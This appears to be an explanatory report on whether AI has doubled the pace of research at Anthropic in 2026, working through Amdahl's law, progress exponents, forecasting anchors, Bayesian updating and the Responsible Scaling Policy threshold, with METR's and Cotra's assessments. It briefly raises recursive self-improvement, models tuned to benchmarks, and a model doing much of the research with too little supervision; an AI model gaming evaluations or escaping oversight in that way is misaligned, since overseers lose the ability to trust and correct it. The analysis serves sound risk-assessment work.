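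Tuning models to the tests is harder to rule out. After the release of Mythos Preview, Forecasting AI Futures suggested that Anthropic might optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would raise the company's index above Epoch AI's independent results. A new benchmark that no company had seen would help, but only once, because companies could then train on similar tasks.

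In September 2026, outsiders saw more evidence of AI research automation in company data than in benchmark results. Anthropic reported that Claude led a quarter of its AI R&D, while Epoch AI's index was rising at its usual rate. Models that Anthropic had not released explained part of the difference. Once METR included them, both kinds of evidence suggested substantial automation at Anthropic, but it was still unclear how much of the faster progress came from AI.

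Low results from both benchmarks and internal company data would be only weakly reassuring. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues considered the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI R&D, so signs of automation could be missing simply because they haven't been measured.

### How much one faster step helps

Amdahl's law follows from adding up the time that each part of a job takes. Let the whole job take one unit of time. AI makes a fraction f of it s times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − f, and the faster part now takes f/s, so dividing the old time by the new time gives

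overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 60 hours of the work four times as fast. Those 60 hours shrink to 15, the other 40 stay the same, and the project takes 55 hours. The overall speed-up is 100/55, or about 1.8x. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 40 hours, so no speed-up of that part can give more than 2.5x overall.

To double the speed of the 100-hour project, the company must cut the 60 hours to 10, a sixfold speed-up. Speeding up that part further can make the whole project at most 2.5 times as fast. After the sixfold speed-up, the company would gain more from speeding up some of the remaining 40 hours.

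The formula assumes that the steps follow one another. In many research teams they overlap, and the slowest step then limits output. Suppose a team can write code for 10 experiments a month, run 15 and analyse 20. It completes 10 a month because coding is the slowest step. If coding becomes four times as fast, the team completes 15, a gain of 1.5x, because it lacks the computing power to run more. Further improvements in coding would not increase that number.

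Amdahl's law also assumes that each project needs the same amount of each kind of work as before. The eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic suggests otherwise. A commenter on Kwa's analysis of that figure pointed out that if coding had taken half of everyone's time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. Since the amount rose eightfold, either each project now involves much more code or much of the code adds little.

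Researchers may be writing code in place of other work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR that coding up an idea could take one or two days, so people did not bother with some experiments. With AI, they try far more ideas. A team that used to argue about which of ten ideas to test can now test all ten, so it writes more code and spends less time arguing.

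Kwa's economic models can give a larger gain than Amdahl's law because they let a team produce more code as coding gets faster. In one common model, the team keeps spending the same share of its time on coding. If coding takes a third of the team's time and becomes eight times as productive, output rises by a factor of 8^(1/3), or 2. Amdahl's law gives 1.4x for the same team. The difference depends on how useful the extra experiments are, which can't be measured by counting lines of code.

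### From faster labour to faster progress

Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the strongest internal model, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures can both be right if progress rises much more slowly than labour. A simple way to write this is

pace of progress = L^a

where L is how many times more useful labour AI provides and a is a fixed exponent. Setting 12^a equal to 2 gives a = ln 2 / ln 12, or about 0.28. With that exponent, each doubling of labour makes progress 21% faster.

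Other published estimates give both a labour gain and a pace of progress, so each also implies an exponent. The last column shows the pace that each exponent gives for a labour gain of 12x.

| Source of the estimate | Labour gain | Pace of progress | Exponent | Pace at 12x labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 40x | 2x | 0.19 | 1.6x |
| Staff polls and METR's estimate | 12x | 2x | 0.28 | 2.0x |
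| Cotra | 10x | 2x | 0.30 | 2.1x |
| Redwood Research | 4x | 1.75x | 0.40 | 2.7x |

All four results at 12x fall within METR's range of 1.3x to 3x, so the staff's answers are consistent with METR's estimate. This agreement is weak, though, because almost any labour gain fits a doubling in the speed of progress with some exponent. A true gain of 4x would require an exponent of 0.5, which is also believable. A gain of 1.55x, Redwood Research's estimate for Mythos Preview, would require an exponent of almost 1.6. A 10% gain in labour would then make progress 16% faster, which is hard to believe when research also needs computing power.

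The calculation uses the reported 12x without adjustment, but that figure is a poor measure of L. Brinsa reports that staff answered the informal Slack polls with emoji reactions. They were rating their own work, whereas L should cover all the work of everyone in the company's research. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. This is worth far more than having ten times as many employees, who would have to coordinate with one another, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

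The calculation also assumes that AI caused the whole doubling. If AI accounts for only about 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, it multiplies the pace by about 1.7 and the exponent falls to 0.21.

A fixed exponent is an assumption. Amdahl's law, which caps the total speedup, gives the same doubling if the 12x applies to about 55% of the work. Cotra's reasoning leads to a third formula, in which research methods improve √L times as fast while training compute grows at its old rate. If methods and compute used to contribute equally to progress, the overall pace becomes (1 + √L)/2 times the old one. This doesn't account for good ideas getting harder to find.

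| Labour gain | Amdahl's law, 55% of the work | Fixed exponent of 0.28 | Formula based on Cotra's reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4x | 1.7x | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| 12x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2.2x |
| 100x | 2.2x | 3.6x | 5.5x |

Up to 12x, the formulas differ by about 0.2, far too little to detect when METR's range runs from 1.3x to 3x. At 100x, the speed of progress either barely increases further or more than doubles again, depending on the formula. People who accept the same current evidence can therefore make completely different forecasts for next year.

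### When progress feeds on itself

Those formulas treat the labour gain as given, but faster research also produces better models sooner, and those models provide more labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham (METR, July 2026), introduces a paper that models this feedback and examines whether it could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

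Whether new generations of models arrive faster and faster depends on whether AI speeds up research by more than the required research grows. Suppose a company takes six months to produce a generation, and each generation doubles the labour that AI provides. If research speed is proportional to that labour raised to the power 0.28, each doubling makes research 1.21 times as fast. But each generation also takes more research than the last, because the easy improvements run out. If it takes 10% more, the time between generations falls from 6 months to 5.4 and then 4.9. If it takes 30% more, the time rises to 6.4 months and then 6.9, even though the labour from AI keeps doubling.

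The exponent matters as much as the supply of easy improvements. If each generation takes 20% more research than the last, the wait between generations grows by about 5% each time with Anthropic's implied exponent of 0.19, hardly changes with 0.28, and shrinks by about 9% with Redwood Research's 0.40. Current estimates are therefore consistent with both self-sustaining acceleration and a gradual slowdown.

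Cotra describes the fast case as a naive extrapolation, which would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. It might not compound, mainly because, as she points out, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. It has to grow even faster to raise the pace again.

The most useful new data would track both the labour gain and the pace of progress over several generations of models. METR saw surveys by team, staff numbers and efficiency data at Anthropic that could start such a series. Measuring two or three more generations the same way would narrow the estimate of the exponent considerably, though by then the company might be much further along the curve.

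### Three anchors for forecasts

An anchor is a quantity that forecasters can measure now and extrapolate to a level they associate with automated research. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, anchors its forecasts on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. Time horizons come from benchmarks, coding uplift mostly from companies and their staff, and revenue from what customers pay.

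The time horizon has the clearest trend, but forecasters must choose a growth rate and a threshold. The time horizon on METR's chart had reached at least 16 hours by May 2026. If it doubles every four months, it will reach a working month of 167 hours in a little over a year and a working year of 2,000 hours in about 28 months, around September 2028. If it doubles every two months, it will reach a working year around July 2027. It is also unclear whether a model that completes year-long test tasks half the time could run a research programme.

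Coding uplift is closer to the research itself, but its current value is uncertain and its growth rate even more so. Estimates for the first half of 2026 range from Redwood Research's 1.75x for engineering with Mythos Preview to the 4x that staff reported. If uplift doubles every six months, starting at 4x instead of 1.75x brings any later milestone forward by about seven months.

Revenue is harder to exaggerate, because customers spend their own money. Todd argues that prices are more likely to understate AI's value than overstate it, since competition from open-source models keeps them down. Revenue also pays for more computing power, so it is partly a leading indicator. Todd calculated that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

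Todd attributes this apparent acceleration to Anthropic's growing share of the total, since OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. In an invented example that shows how strong this effect can be, one company starts with revenue of $1 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with $100 million and grows 10-fold.

| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of the total |
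| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1.0 billion | $0.1 billion | $1.1 billion | – |
| 1 | $3.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $4.5 billion | 4.1x |
| 2 | $12.3 billion | $10.0 billion | $22.3 billion | 4.9x |
| 3 | $42.9 billion | $100.0 billion | $142.9 billion | 6.4x |

The total accelerates every year even though neither company's growth rate changes. A forecaster who extrapolated that acceleration would far overestimate growth once the faster company made up most of the total. Todd notes that the industry's growth really would accelerate if Anthropic kept growing tenfold after becoming the larger part, but no one could have known in the spring whether it would.

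The anchors differ most on real work. Naam finds that the forecasts in *AI 2027* were higher than OpenAI's internal data, as were extensions of METR's chart. Revenue can't resolve this difference, because a customer may pay a lot for a model that does thousands of short tasks.

Anthropic's Automation Index is a fourth anchor, and it suggests an early date. thezvi quotes Todd's calculation that on the current trend, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. With so few months of published data, the forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Claude led about 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through those figures reaches 90% around the end of 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which is common when a new technology spreads, reaches 92% by February 2027. Even 90% at AL4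 would not be full automation, because people would still supervise and approve the work.

Averaging the dates from all four anchors would hide these differences. Comparing what each anchor leaves out is more informative. Time horizons leave out open-ended work, coding uplift leaves out non-coding work, revenue leaves out research itself, and the Automation Index leaves out the importance of each task.

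### How much a second piece of evidence adds

Bayes' rule can combine evidence without counting every high figure as new confirmation. A likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Updating a probability means converting it to odds, multiplying by the likelihood ratio, and converting back.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that research at a company has become twice as fast. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Benchmark scores then jump, which is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds rise to 0.75. Then a staff survey reports large gains, a result that is twice as likely if the claim is true. The odds rise to 1.5, and the probability is 1.5/2.5, or 60%.

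This assumes that the survey adds information that the benchmark scores did not provide, but the scores may influence the survey answers. Staff see the scores, and some respondents may have built the new model. Someone who has just read that it broke every record may well remember the past month as more productive than it was.

Suppose that after a jump in scores, the survey would show large gains 90% of the time if research speed had doubled and 75% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then only 90/75, or 1.2, so the odds rise from 0.75 to 0.9 and the probability is 47% instead of 60%.

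| Starting probability | Both results independent | Survey partly repeats the benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 24% | 16% |
| 20% | 60% | 47% |
| 50% | 86% | 78% |

The starting probability matters more than the overlap, which helps explain why people with different expectations could read the same results in 2026 and still disagree widely. Their probabilities should still move in the same direction, and anyone whose probability does not change after strong evidence ought to be able to say what evidence would have changed it.

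Overlap is a serious problem with the reports from autumn 2026. METR used Anthropic's index, and Cotra bases her argument on METR's report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources. METR also saw evidence that it could not publish, so its conclusion adds something to the index. Cotra's article adds an argument about what the evidence means, but no further observations of Anthropic's research.

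Selective publication weakens evidence in a similar way. If a company publishes a survey only when the results are impressive, every published survey will be impressive, whether or not research has become faster. A company can avoid this by committing, before it knows the results, to publish its next four surveys.

Evidence from elsewhere is more useful because it shares fewer sources of error. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), by Cunningham and Nate Rush, examines public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models have raised the rate of discovery. New algorithms are part of AI research, and outsiders can count them without asking a company's staff how productive they feel. The count could still be too low, because it would miss discoveries that a company keeps secret.

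### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic has to combine the evidence in practice. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safety measures to what its models can do, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the company meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

1. It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
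2. AI's automation of the research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Because of the word "expects," a leading indicator can count. Anthropic does not have to wait for a year of finished models if it has good reason to think the next ones will arrive twice as fast. The second condition also requires only a plausible cause, which is much easier to establish than a measured share.

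The choice of baseline makes the first condition harder to judge. METR compared the recent trend of 29 index points a year with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which was about 15. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year without much help from AI, a doubling would require 36, and the current pace would be only 1.6 times the baseline. METR's baseline could also be too high. If AI had already made progress 10% faster during that earlier period, the pace without it would have been 13.6 points a year, and the current pace would be 2.1 times that.

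The threshold is meant as an early warning. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors), Rodriguez writes that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. These steps take time, so a warning that came only after the doubling was certain would come late.

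### The August risk report

Benzinga reported that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, concluded that it had not reached the threshold because it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* notes that the report showed capabilities growing faster than linearly, though Anthropic judged that this fell short of a doubling over "pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". The post also says that the report treats automated R&D less formally than misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

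METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less confident. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

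METR was right about the wording. If the central estimate was 1.95 and the uncertainty followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true value was above 2 would be about 43%. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was too high would lower this, perhaps to a third. "Not yet" would still be the more likely answer, but someone deciding how urgently to secure the models would want to know that the company saw a serious chance of being wrong.

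METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, and considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. This verdict was also more moderate than a finding that Anthropic had broken its policy. Both judgments can be true because research can go twice as fast under close human direction without any model being able to cause a catastrophe. In its May review of the February report, METR had complained that Anthropic overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation, but the August report did at least estimate this acceleration.

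There is a good case for Anthropic's reasoning. Its public statement matched its central estimate, which was below 2. Its threshold covers overall progress, while the index mostly measures tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, where AI probably helps most. It was also hard to tell how much of the speed-up came from AI. By Brinsa's account, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Announcing a dramatic acceleration on this evidence could have alarmed governments and encouraged competitors to hurry, and the trend might then have faded.

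Anthropic also gave outsiders most of what they needed to criticise it. It let METR compare the private report with the public one and publish an unfavourable conclusion. thezvi was sceptical of such reports at first but says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they reveal a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that the company did not have to disclose. The weakness is that the doubts about the doubling were in the private version, so they could affect only METR's view.

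### The share offering and Cotra's argument

In November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A filing for a share offering has to warn of important risks, so Anthropic had a legal reason to mention the possibility even if it thought a doubling was still some way off. But the statement is also a clear change from August, and it is consistent with a pace that had been rising. An acceleration just below 2x in July could easily have passed 2x by October, so the two judgments could both be right.

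Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She says METR's estimate of roughly 2x satisfies the first condition. For the second, she relies on METR's view that AI is probably the main reason progress is still faster, and on its confidence that training compute did not cause the change. METR's findings easily meet the second condition, since the policy requires only a plausible link to AI.

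The first is closer. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x, and its baseline may differ from the policy's. Brinsa adds that METR's 95% interval for the index estimate covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR also found that most of its alternative analyses, which gave figures from 1.1x to 2.9x, fit the data about equally well.

The policy can also be read more strictly, as requiring AI alone to double the pace. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the old pace plus AI's contribution is 1.8 times the old pace, slightly short of the threshold. Cotra's summary supports the looser reading, in which overall progress must double and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic will state where it stands relative to the policy in its promised analysis of its own pace, according to ETV Bharat. It could settle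 which reading applies by including its baseline, in index points a year, and the share of the increase that it requires AI to explain.

On the looser reading, the chance that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October is probably a little better than even. That is enough to justify strengthening security and monitoring, because doing so a few months early would only take some money and researchers' time, which is much less serious than the risks of doing so a few months late. In those months, someone could steal a model that makes AI research twice as fast, or the model could do a large share of the company's research with too little supervision.
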